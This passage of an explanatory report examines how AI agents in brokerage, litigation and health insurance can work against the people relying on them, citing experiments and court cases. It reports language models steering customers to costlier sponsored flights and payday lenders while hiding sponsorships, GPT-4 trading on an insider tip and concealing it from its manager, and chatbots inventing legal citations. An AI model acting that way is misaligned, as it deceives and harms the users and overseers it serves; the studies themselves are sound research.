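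As an invented example, suppose a client has $50,000 in the service, including $5,000 in cash. If the bank pays her 0.5% on the cash and lends it at 3%, it keeps $125 a year. If a portfolio with the same risk and less cash would have grown by 6.3% instead of 6%, she is $150 worse off. Her statement shows a gain of $3,000, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. They agreed to pay clients $187 million, made up of about $52 million in surrendered profits and interest and a $135 million penalty.

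### A flight at twice the price

Schwab itself decided on the cash, but a provider that uses a language model may only need to hint at what it wants. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 23 models acted as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

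Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, journey times or stops, so a ban on lying would not have prevented any of this.

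*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. These rates are approximate because another language model classified the replies. With two other classifiers, the averages for the same replies were 65% and 71%.

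The models don't seem to have been pursuing the company's profit. GPT-3.5's rate changed by at most 7 percentage points when Maier and colleagues raised the site's commission from 1% to 20%, but it rose by about 80 points when they raised the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000. This pattern looks more like a model following its instructions unless the customer plainly can't afford the result.

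Customers could protect themselves with one extra sentence. Asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one cut the ten models' rate from 47% to 1%. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut it to 2%, so the table probably matters less than the instruction to choose the cheapest. This works for flights that differ mainly in price, but a saver choosing a pension fund may not know what rule to give.

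It also wouldn't help someone who shouldn't buy the product at all. When the system prompt told the ten models to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, they named one to a customer in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials.

### Do people notice?

The customers in those experiments were not real people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 people who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows what proportion of the books participants named were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

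| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting made little difference to what people chose unless the chatbot was told to persuade them. The warning and labels helped people recognise the sponsored books, but the share who chose one fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be chance. The persuading chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book, and often described the others flatly or added caveats. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the others. This is hard for a shopper to spot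 because she doesn't know what the chatbot left out.

There is little evidence that these shoppers lost anything. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the rest. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and those persuaded by a chatbot were about as likely to keep it as those who had used the search engine. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people, but how much they lose depends on how much worse the sponsored product is. The flights in Wu and colleagues' study were much worse value, but a real traveller might have refused to pay the fare.

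Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among their five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which had most often resisted the hint about flights. A model's restraint may therefore protect customers when a provider only hints at what it wants, but not when the provider gives explicit instructions.

### GPT-4 and the insider tip

An agent can also deceive the firm that runs it. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated company that was under pressure to perform. GPT-4 had been told that insider trading was unacceptable, according to the business school IMD. It received an illegal tip, traded on it, then hid the reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. The company wanted profit, but presumably not from a crime that could cost it far more than the trade earned.

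*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that GPT-4 continued a story the researchers had supplied, which doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. GPT-4's likelihood of making the trade also depended heavily on whether the instructions stressed profit or strongly discouraged such behaviour. A misled manager may not care whether the agent intended to deceive. But if the behaviour depends so heavily on the prompt, the simulation is a poor guide to how often it would happen in a real brokerage.

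*When Agents Collude* (2026) reuses the scenario to test agents under five kinds of pressure. In one version, missing the profit target could lead to layoffs and the agent's deletion. In another, the agent first rejects the tip in writing and then faces the same decision. The experiment separately measures whether an agent makes the trade, whether it misreports it, and whether it keeps lying when questioned. The last measure is useful because a manager who can get the truth by asking has an easy remedy.

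GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 2023 result shows that such deception is possible, not how common it is among current agents.

### Profit per client

In the flight and book experiments, the provider's instructions favoured the sponsors. Competition could have a similar effect without such instructions. Suppose a brokerage tries several versions of its agent and keeps whichever earns the most profit per client. One version happens to suggest trades slightly more often, or to list commission-paying funds first. It earns more, so the brokerage keeps it and tests variations of it. After many rounds the agent may be good at exploiting clients, though nobody asked for that. Reinforcement learning with profit as the reward could produce the same result.

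The evidence that an agent can work against the person who relies on it is indirect. *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services* (Phillips, 2024) cites work by Takanobu Mizuta in which a self-learning trader came to manipulate the market, although its designer had not intended it. That trader harmed other investors, not its own principal. But an agent rewarded only for profit gets the same reward whether it earns the money by serving clients or by exploiting them.

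Competition makes it harder for a firm to avoid profiting at its clients' expense. Suppose two brokerages each need $100 a year per client. One charges a $100 fee, while the other charges nothing and makes $100 by steering clients into products that cost them $150. Clients who compare only the fees choose the second and end up $50 worse off than they would have been with the first.

### Would customers leave?

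Steering clients is profitable for the firm only if enough of them stay. Suppose a client brings in *m* dollars a year and a fraction *c* of clients leave each year, so the average client is worth *m*/*c* in total. If steering adds *e* dollars a year but raises the fraction who leave by *q*, the average client is then worth (*m* + *e*)/(*c* + *q*). The firm gains if *e*/*m* is greater than *q*/*c*. For example, if a client brings in $100 a year, 10% of clients leave each year and steering adds $30, the firm gains only if fewer than 13% leave each year after steering begins.

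A firm could easily miss a rise of that size. In a one-month test with 1,000 clients in each group, about 11 steered clients would leave, compared with 8 of the others. That difference would look like chance, while a 30% increase in revenue would be obvious. A firm that relies on short tests could therefore adopt a harmful agent even if the agent will lose the firm money in the long run.

Customers also have to notice steering before they can leave because of it. When Salvi and colleagues told chatbots to persuade participants, 22% of participants reported any bias, or 15% if the persuasion was subtle. If steering drove away that share of a brokerage's clients each year, it would be a disaster for the brokerage. But these participants were answering a survey that asked about bias, and clients who notice bias may not leave. Even after the researchers had explained everything, the proportion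 who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The proportion hardly changed among those who used the search engine, so people may be less forgiving of a chatbot.

Being honest can also hurt a provider's reputation. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which users trusted an AI less when it disclosed that a product they had asked about was an advert. A provider that hides its sponsors may therefore look more neutral than one that names them. The paper also points out that if a free, ad-supported assistant gets better, customers have less reason to pay for the version without adverts. This gives a company that offers both a reason to limit improvements to the free one.

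Maier and colleagues expect comparison sites to limit overcharging, as they did for air fares. This is plausible for products with a clear price, although companies often pay to appear on such sites, which creates another conflict of interest. Advice is harder to compare. And some people can't switch when it matters, such as a policyholder whose insurer's system is already assessing her claim.

### What a legal duty adds

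A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put a client's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) says conversational agents currently owe their users no such duty, and argues that agents with a conflict of interest should disclose it, remove it or refuse to serve. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest disclosure would protect users the least of these three. The company behind an agent may have duties, as American investment advisers do, but the SEC has withdrawn a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in advisers' software.

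The Schwab case shows that enforcing such duties can take years, since the settlement came more than three years after the period it covered. A week before the settlement, a judge had dismissed a class action in which clients claimed that the robo-adviser's cash holdings had cost them as much as $500 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine*. The robo-adviser still held cash after the settlement, but in *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, the company urged clients to understand how it earned income from that cash.

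The penalty was large compared with the profit. Schwab paid $186.5 million in total, according to figures published by NYU Law. This included about $46 million in surrendered profits, $5.6 million in interest and a penalty of about $135 million. If the surrendered profits were everything Schwab gained, it paid about four times what it made. A firm that cared only about money would still expect to come out ahead if it thought the chance of getting caught was less than about one in four.

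## What happens to people when both sides of a legal dispute use AI?

If AI makes legal work cheaper for both sides of a dispute, each side may do more of it, spend as much as before and get much the same results. If only one side has good AI, it will probably win more often at the other's expense. In American courts, many more people have sued without a lawyer since chatbots became common, and each case involves more paperwork, but these people still rarely win.

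### A contest over a deposit

Suppose the saver and her former landlord both claim a $100 deposit that a third party is holding. Each can pay for legal work, such as research and motions (requests to the judge), and each one's chance of winning equals their share of all the work done. If she does *x* units of work and he does *y*, she wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If a unit costs her *c*, her expected gain is

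100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*

She adds work until one more unit raises her expected winnings by exactly what it costs, which happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*. If a unit costs the landlord *d*, he stops when 100*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = *d*. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *cx* = *dy*, so both sides spend the same amount of money, even if one of them gets more work for it. Adding the two equations gives *x* + *y* = 100/(*c* + *d*). Her chance of winning is therefore *p* = *d*/(*c* + *d*). Each side spends 100*p*(1 − *p*), and her expected gain after paying for her work is 100*p*².

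The table shows the results when a unit of work costs $1 without AI and 50 cents with it.

| Who uses AI | Total work | Each side spends | Saver's chance | Saver's net gain | Landlord's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 units | $25 | 50% | $25 | $25 |
| Only the landlord | 67 units | $22 | 33% | $11 | $44 |
| Both | 100 units | $25 | 50% | $25 | $25 |

When both sides use AI, neither gains anything, and the judge has twice as much to read. But neither can safely do without it. AI is worth about $19 to the saver if the landlord doesn't have it and about $14 if he does. If AI costs $10, both will buy it, and each will end up with $15 instead of the $25 they would have had if neither bought it.

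Both would do better to settle. But if only the landlord has AI, he can expect $44 from fighting and the tenant can expect $11. If they settle and split equally the $44 they would have spent on the fight, he gets $67 of the deposit and she gets $33. His advantage costs her $17 even if neither of them files anything.

### Judges can ignore volume, and the truth counts

In a real court, longer arguments are not always better. Suppose a party has to do four times as much work to double its odds. If both sides have equal costs, each then spends only $12.50. If only the landlord has AI, his chance of winning rises to 59% instead of 67%.

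Some judges ignore extra filings. In *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*, Thubron describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten lawsuit failed within a month. He came back with a typed complaint and 50 additional filings, written with ChatGPT and Claude. The court dismissed that case too, and the judge ordered staff to shred anything further he sent. But staff had already had to process every document he had filed.

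The evidence also matters. Suppose it favours the saver so strongly that each unit of her legal work counts as much as three of the landlord's. She wins 75% of the time if both sides have AI or neither does, but only 60% if he alone has it. Unequal access to AI can therefore make someone lose a case she should have won. The model leaves out a possible benefit of more legal work, which sometimes helps a judge find the truth.

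### Will AI make disputes cheaper?

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) makes an argument much like the one in the last row of the table. It distinguishes the documents lawyers produce from the results clients want, such as a good settlement. AI can make documents cheaper, but if a client's result depends on outdoing the other side, both sides will need more documents to get the same result.

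The main precedent Curl and colleagues cite is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Search software could have made this cheaper, but computers also gave the parties far more documents to demand. Large companies reported that their average spending on big cases rose from $66 million a year in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show how much of this increase digitisation caused.

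In the deposit example, each side pays only for its own work, but in real discovery a litigant can also make work for its opponent. If a request costs $10 to write and $1,000 to answer, it may be worth sending just to push the other side towards a settlement. AI that drafts such requests could make disputes more expensive, unless it also makes answering them cheaper.

Curl and colleagues expect two other obstacles even if this competition has limits. Rules against practising law without a licence may keep AI tools from the people who need them, and judges need time to read and decide. They don't think high costs are inevitable, and they propose reforms to the courts and the legal profession.

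In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2021) expected technology to unsettle the rules of litigation rather than replace lawyers and judges with robots. They examined how predictive coding, software that sorts documents for discovery, changes who bears the costs of a lawsuit. Their question matters here because the second and third rows of the table differ only in who has the technology.

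Companies that often go to court have advantages over people who go once. Engstrom and Engstrom's *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* lists access to specialists, low start-up costs and the ability to pursue favourable rules as well as individual wins. These companies can also spread the cost of software over many cases. A system that costs $100,000 a year adds only $2 per case for a company that files 50,000 lawsuits a year, but a person with one dispute could never justify buying it.

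### Debt collectors and people who don't reply

Debt collection shows what can happen when only one side automates. Debt-collection lawsuits in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to Curl and colleagues, as technology helped collectors buy old debts and sue cheaply. More than 70% of the people they sue lose by default, meaning the court rules against them because they never respond, even though many of these lawsuits have no merit.

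The contest model suggests one reason why some debtors don't respond. Suppose a collector claims $2,000 from a debtor, and legal work costs her nine times as much as it costs the collector because the collector files the same forms thousands of times. She would win one time in ten and could expect to gain $20 after legal costs by fighting, less than she would lose by taking a day off work. If AI cut her costs to three times the collector's, she would win one time in four and could expect to gain $125. She would still probably lose, but replying might now be worthwhile. She might gain much more if the collector had no proof of the debt and was relying on her not to reply.

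New York has a form that lets people answer a debt lawsuit by ticking boxes. One box is for "laches", the defence that the other side waited unreasonably long to sue. A chatbot could explain the term in seconds, but it is unclear whether the law allows it to. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form, it asked a federal court to protect the volunteers from New York's rules on unlicensed legal practice. A judge issued an order protecting them, but an appeals court threw it out.

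Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites evidence from state courts that companies are also using AI to file lawsuits, particularly over debts. Some courts have already responded to the large number of debt cases by handing them to assistants or relaxing their standards of evidence, which makes it easier for weak claims to succeed.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

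In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved somebody without a lawyer. By 2025 the share had risen to 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490.

Nearly all the growth came from people who were suing. The number of defendants without lawyers fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,900. If AI caused the growth, it has so far helped people start federal cases much more than defend themselves. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is giving a clear account of the facts, and there was little increase in patent or securities cases.

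Georgetown Law objects that hard times could also explain the rise in self-represented filings, because people with growing debts end up in court and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 federal agencies also cut back on cases they used to bring on behalf of the public. Self-represented filings rose by 42% from 2008 to 2012, around the last great recession, but they rose by 52% in only two years from 2023 to 2025, so hardship alone seems unlikely to explain the recent rise.

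There is also direct evidence that people are using AI. Shah and Levy used software that detects AI-written text to check 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The software flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law calls such detectors unreliable, particularly on writing by non-native English speakers. But this one flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms probably account for little of the increase.

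State courts, which handle most American lawsuits, may have changed even more. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026. In Santa Clara, one of the two counties, the share was 72% for people without lawyers and 34% for lawyers, according to Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts*. These percentages are rough because different AI detectors can give very different answers.

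### More paperwork, but similar results

The federal data fit the model's prediction of more work and unchanged results fairly well. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing, in the first 180 days of a case. By mid-2025, the average had risen from 16.9 to 23.3 in cases with a self-represented party, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where every party had a lawyer. Cases took about as long as before.

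Shah and Levy suggest that this could be the start of an arms race. Their guess is reasonable, but the rise doesn't show that one party is filing more because its opponent is. The two averages come from different sets of cases, not from the two sides of the same case, and they include the court's own orders. Researchers would have to count each side's filings within the same cases to show that the parties are responding to each other.

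Results for people without lawyers changed little. The table shows how their cases ended, among those that closed within 180 days.

| Result | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law sees the fall in losses as a possible improvement, but most of these people were suing, and for them a dismissal usually amounts to a loss. Losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%. The number of settlements is more encouraging, rising from about 390 of these cases each quarter to more than 900 by 2025. Many more people are getting something from a lawsuit, though many more are also paying a $405 filing fee for a case that a judge dismisses.

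*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that judges in civil rights and similar cases were more likely to dismiss complaints that showed signs of AI use, and dismissed them earlier. ("Pro se" means representing yourself in court.) These complaints cited more cases but won no more often. They came disproportionately from people suing for the first time, who may have had weaker claims, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI made any particular case worse.

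Judges' accounts help explain why better-looking documents don't win more cases. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state says people who used to file one or two motions can now file "10 motions in 20 minutes", often citing law that has nothing to do with their case. Another judge says people sometimes file AI-written replies that give her reasons to dismiss their own case, because they can't tell a good argument from a bad one. A third says AI has made such filings somewhat more coherent, and that the only invented citations he has seen came from lawyers.

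Without AI, some people would not sue at all. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a father and son who approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations over claims of discrimination against Asian American applicants. None took the case, so the two wrote their complaints with AI and have had some early success.

These people used AI to write documents that they filed themselves. Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson tested learned agents that conduct a dispute against each other from the first complaint to a settlement or judgment. The experiments on haggling agents come closer, but they had no judge, evidence or law. The model's prediction for two such agents is therefore untested.

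### Invented citations

A person can also lose because her own AI is unreliable, whatever the other side does. Language models sometimes invent court cases. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. By October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal data company Vaquill. Of the American decisions, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October.

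In some of these decisions, the judge only gave a warning. The database doesn't show how often AI invents cases because, as Charlotin notes, it doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Among decisions against American lawyers that included a sum of money, the median was $3,000. By about March 2026, courts had fined at least 24 Americans without lawyers over their use of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

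The other side loses too, because it has to spend time looking for cited cases that don't exist. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that an Alabama court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 for the time his opponents had spent on his fabrications. A person who couldn't afford a lawyer is unlikely to be able to pay that much.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that some New York judges may hold people without lawyers to the same standard as lawyers when they use AI. People representing themselves would then have to review what they file and could face penalties if they don't review it properly. The paper reports finding no research on whether people without legal training can judge the quality of AI's legal writing.

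Bad advice from a chatbot can do more damage than a false citation. In early 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. If that is true, she gave up a lawyer and risked her settlement, and the insurer had to pay to fight the same dispute twice.

### Would AI help more people to win?

According to Shah and Levy, experiments have shown that legal help from humans improves results for the people who receive it. But Georgetown Law argues there is little evidence that technology for people without lawyers helps them.

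Court records can't settle the question, because people who use AI differ in other ways from people who don't. For a better test, researchers could offer an AI tool to a random half of the people sued over debts in one court, then compare how many in each half replied, how many had to pay and how much. Debt cases would work well for this experiment because so many people now lose without replying that even a modest tool could make a measurable difference.

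## What happens to policyholders when insurers, doctors and patients all use AI?

Policyholders lose money when an insurer wrongly denies a claim and they don't appeal. In America's private Medicare plans, patients and their doctors appeal only about one denial in nine, even though most appeals succeed. There is much less evidence that doctors' and insurers' AI raise costs by reacting to each other. Higher premiums for loyal customers, the best-documented harm in pricing, can also result from one insurer's model alone.

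### From the clinic to the appeal

Suppose the saver hurts her back and her doctor gives her an injection that costs $1,000. Software at the clinic reads the doctor's notes and suggests codes to identify the treatment for the insurer. The insurer's software checks the codes against its rules and past claims, then approves payment or recommends a denial, which one of the insurer's doctors may have to sign. The saver can ask a chatbot to write her appeal.

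| Step | Who sets the goal | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The clinic, which wants full payment | The clinic if the code is too low, the insurer and often the patient if it is too high |
| Review | The insurer, which wants to pay only what the policy covers | The insurer if it pays too much, the patient or clinic if it pays too little |
| Denial | The insurer, which decides how long its doctors spend on each case | The patient, or the clinic if its contract stops it from billing her |
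| Appeal | The patient | The patient, if the letter is weak or late |

A coding mistake can cost the saver money even if the insurer pays promptly. Her deductible is the amount she must spend each year before the insurance starts paying. If she hasn't reached it, and the software bills a $130 visit as a $180 one, she pays the extra $50.

### Why wrong denials can be profitable

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the American government's health insurance, which mainly covers people over 65. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. In 2024 they denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of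 the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

Appeals are even rarer in plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. For 2024, KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 85 million denied claims from doctors and hospitals in the insurers' networks and about 263,000 appeals, or three for every thousand denials. KFF says insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, though its raw counts give 63%. On either figure, about one denial in 900 was overturned on appeal. Administrative problems made up 25% of the reasons for denial, and lack of medical necessity 5%.

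Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims like the saver's, and each appeal costs it $200 to handle. At the Medicare Advantage rates, 115 patients appeal and 93 win. The insurer pays them $93,000 and spends $23,000 on the appeals, so it saves $884,000 by denying the claims. If half the patients appealed and won just as often, it would still save nearly $500,000.

More generally, let a claim be worth *v*, let a fraction *a* of patients appeal and a fraction *u* of those win, and let an appeal cost the insurer *k*. A wrong denial then saves the insurer

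*v* − *a*(*uv* + *k*)

on average. With the figures above, this is positive unless more than 99% of patients appeal. The formula leaves out fines, lawsuits and customers who leave, so a real insurer has more to lose.

The insurer does not have to plan any of this. If it counts only reversed denials as mistakes, it will record 93 errors in 1,000 denials and conclude that its software is more than 90% accurate, although every denial was wrong. A program trained on those records would learn to make the same denials.

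A high success rate on appeal doesn't prove that most denials are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that some original requests may have lacked a document the insurer needed.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

When an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds, one of its doctors usually has to approve the denial. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict program is about whether the company's doctors really made the decisions.

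The program compares a patient who has left hospital with about six million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care she will need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By the newsletter's account, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

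In a joint court filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth forced its nurses and doctors to follow the program's prediction, although its contracts promised that physicians would decide. UnitedHealth says in the same filing that physicians, not AI, made the decisions. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied nearly all the allegations.

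HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against such practices, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, not just to the average, it would have left staff almost no room for judgment.

The newsletter also explains the common social media claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to the complaint, patients won about 90% of their appeals but appealed only about 0.2% of denials, so about 18 of every 10,000 denials were reversed on appeal. Nobody tested the 9,980 that patients did not appeal, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

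A Senate investigation provides firmer evidence. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), it found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after 2019, when the insurer started using the nH Predict program and the services of naviHealth, the company behind it. Because UnitedHealth introduced both together, the increase doesn't show how much the program contributed.

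No court has decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. In the March 2026 order, a magistrate judge told the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose, its expected savings and how managers assessed the staff who used it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or data.

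The magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence on 1 September 2026, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The company wanted to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the plaintiffs say in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members paid premiums for a physician's review they did not get. On that theory, even members who never had a claim denied lost money.

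The plaintiffs want to represent all affected members, but the court has not yet ruled on this. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave them until 31 December to request this and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In its September ruling, the court told both sides to propose later dates.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

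Cigna's system, PxDx, compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. When they didn't match, doctors signed off on denials in batches. A Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal. The company said that PxDx did not use AI, and that it checked claims only after treatment, so it did not block care. But patients may then have to pay for treatment they have already had.

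If Cigna's description is right, PxDx follows written rules and is not an agent that learned from data. But a mistake in the list would affect every matching claim, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would be unlikely to notice it.

nH Predict and PxDx can each harm a patient without another agent being involved, even if she and her doctor use no software.

### Coding software against review software

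Software on both sides can also raise costs. Suppose a clinic's coding software adds $50 to the bill for each of 200 visits, and the insurer's software cancels half of the increases. The clinic collects an extra $5,000. If each side pays $2,000 for its software, the clinic ends up $3,000 ahead and the insurer $7,000 behind. The $4,000 difference goes to the software companies. The insurer can try to recover its $7,000 by raising premiums. As in the contest over the saver's deposit, neither side can safely stop using its software.

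Some of the higher bills may be correct, because doctors sometimes bill for less care than they provided. Insurers have a reason not to resist higher bills too hard, because American law generally requires them to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and on improving it. At the 80% limit, an insurer that pays $80 more in bills can charge $100 more in premiums and keep $20 for its own costs and profit. Competition from cheaper insurers may stop it from raising premiums this way.

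KFF's figures show no clear surge in denials. The rate for HealthCare.gov plans was about the same in 2024 as in 2023. In Medicare Advantage it rose from 6.4% to 7.7%, but it had been 7.4% in 2022. These figures predate the newest AI tools and don't show which claims were coded or reviewed by software. The HealthCare.gov rate also excludes claims that an insurer first denied and later paid, so insurers could reject many more claims, and clinics could resubmit them, without changing the rate. AI's effect on bills and premiums is even harder to isolate, because both also rise when patients are sicker or care costs more.

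Payment disputes between doctors and insurers show how much one side can gain from filing in bulk. A 2020 law protects patients from surprise bills by sending some of these disputes to an arbitrator. HaloMD, which files disputes for doctors, started 22% of all cases in the second quarter of 2025 and won 82% of its disputes, according to TechTarget's *Judge dismisses No Surprises Act lawsuit against HaloMD*. The insurer Anthem sued, alleging that nearly half of the disputes HaloMD and its clients had brought against it were ineligible. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in April 2026 because the law limits what courts can review. TechTarget does not say that HaloMD uses AI, but AI could make this kind of filing cheaper for everyone.

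### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year trial in six states. Six companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as injections for back pain.

There is a good case for more checks. Traditional Medicare generally pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more. Skin substitutes, which treat severe wounds, cost Medicare $10.3 billion in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Their average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years.

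But the reviewers gain from denying requests. Their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to a government audit quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts their share at up to 25% of the savings and reports that Medicare's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

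A clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its fee if the patient wins an appeal. The second rule may have little effect. In 2022, patients and doctors appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals, so fewer than 2% of denials were reversed on appeal. At the same rates, a company due $250 for a denial would keep about $245 on average. Resubmitted requests may reduce the company's earnings more, because it earns nothing if Medicare ends up paying.

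Use of the treatments fell. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country from January to June 2026, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other listed services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that use of services outside the programme did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the fall.

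Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, which might have reduced treatment even if people had reviewed every request.

Some patients had to wait for care that Medicare later approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran who was unable to walk and needed a steroid injection. A WISeR company denied it after three weeks, and approval took another four. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports widespread delays and denials. The foundation opposes much of the programme, but Medicare's letters support part of its account. Hanson reports that officials challenged four of the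 six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable denials in the first three months.

### Will AI help patients to appeal?

AI might help policyholders most by getting more of them to appeal denied claims. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults knew they could take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert. A chatbot could explain these options, find the deadline and write the appeal letter in a few minutes.

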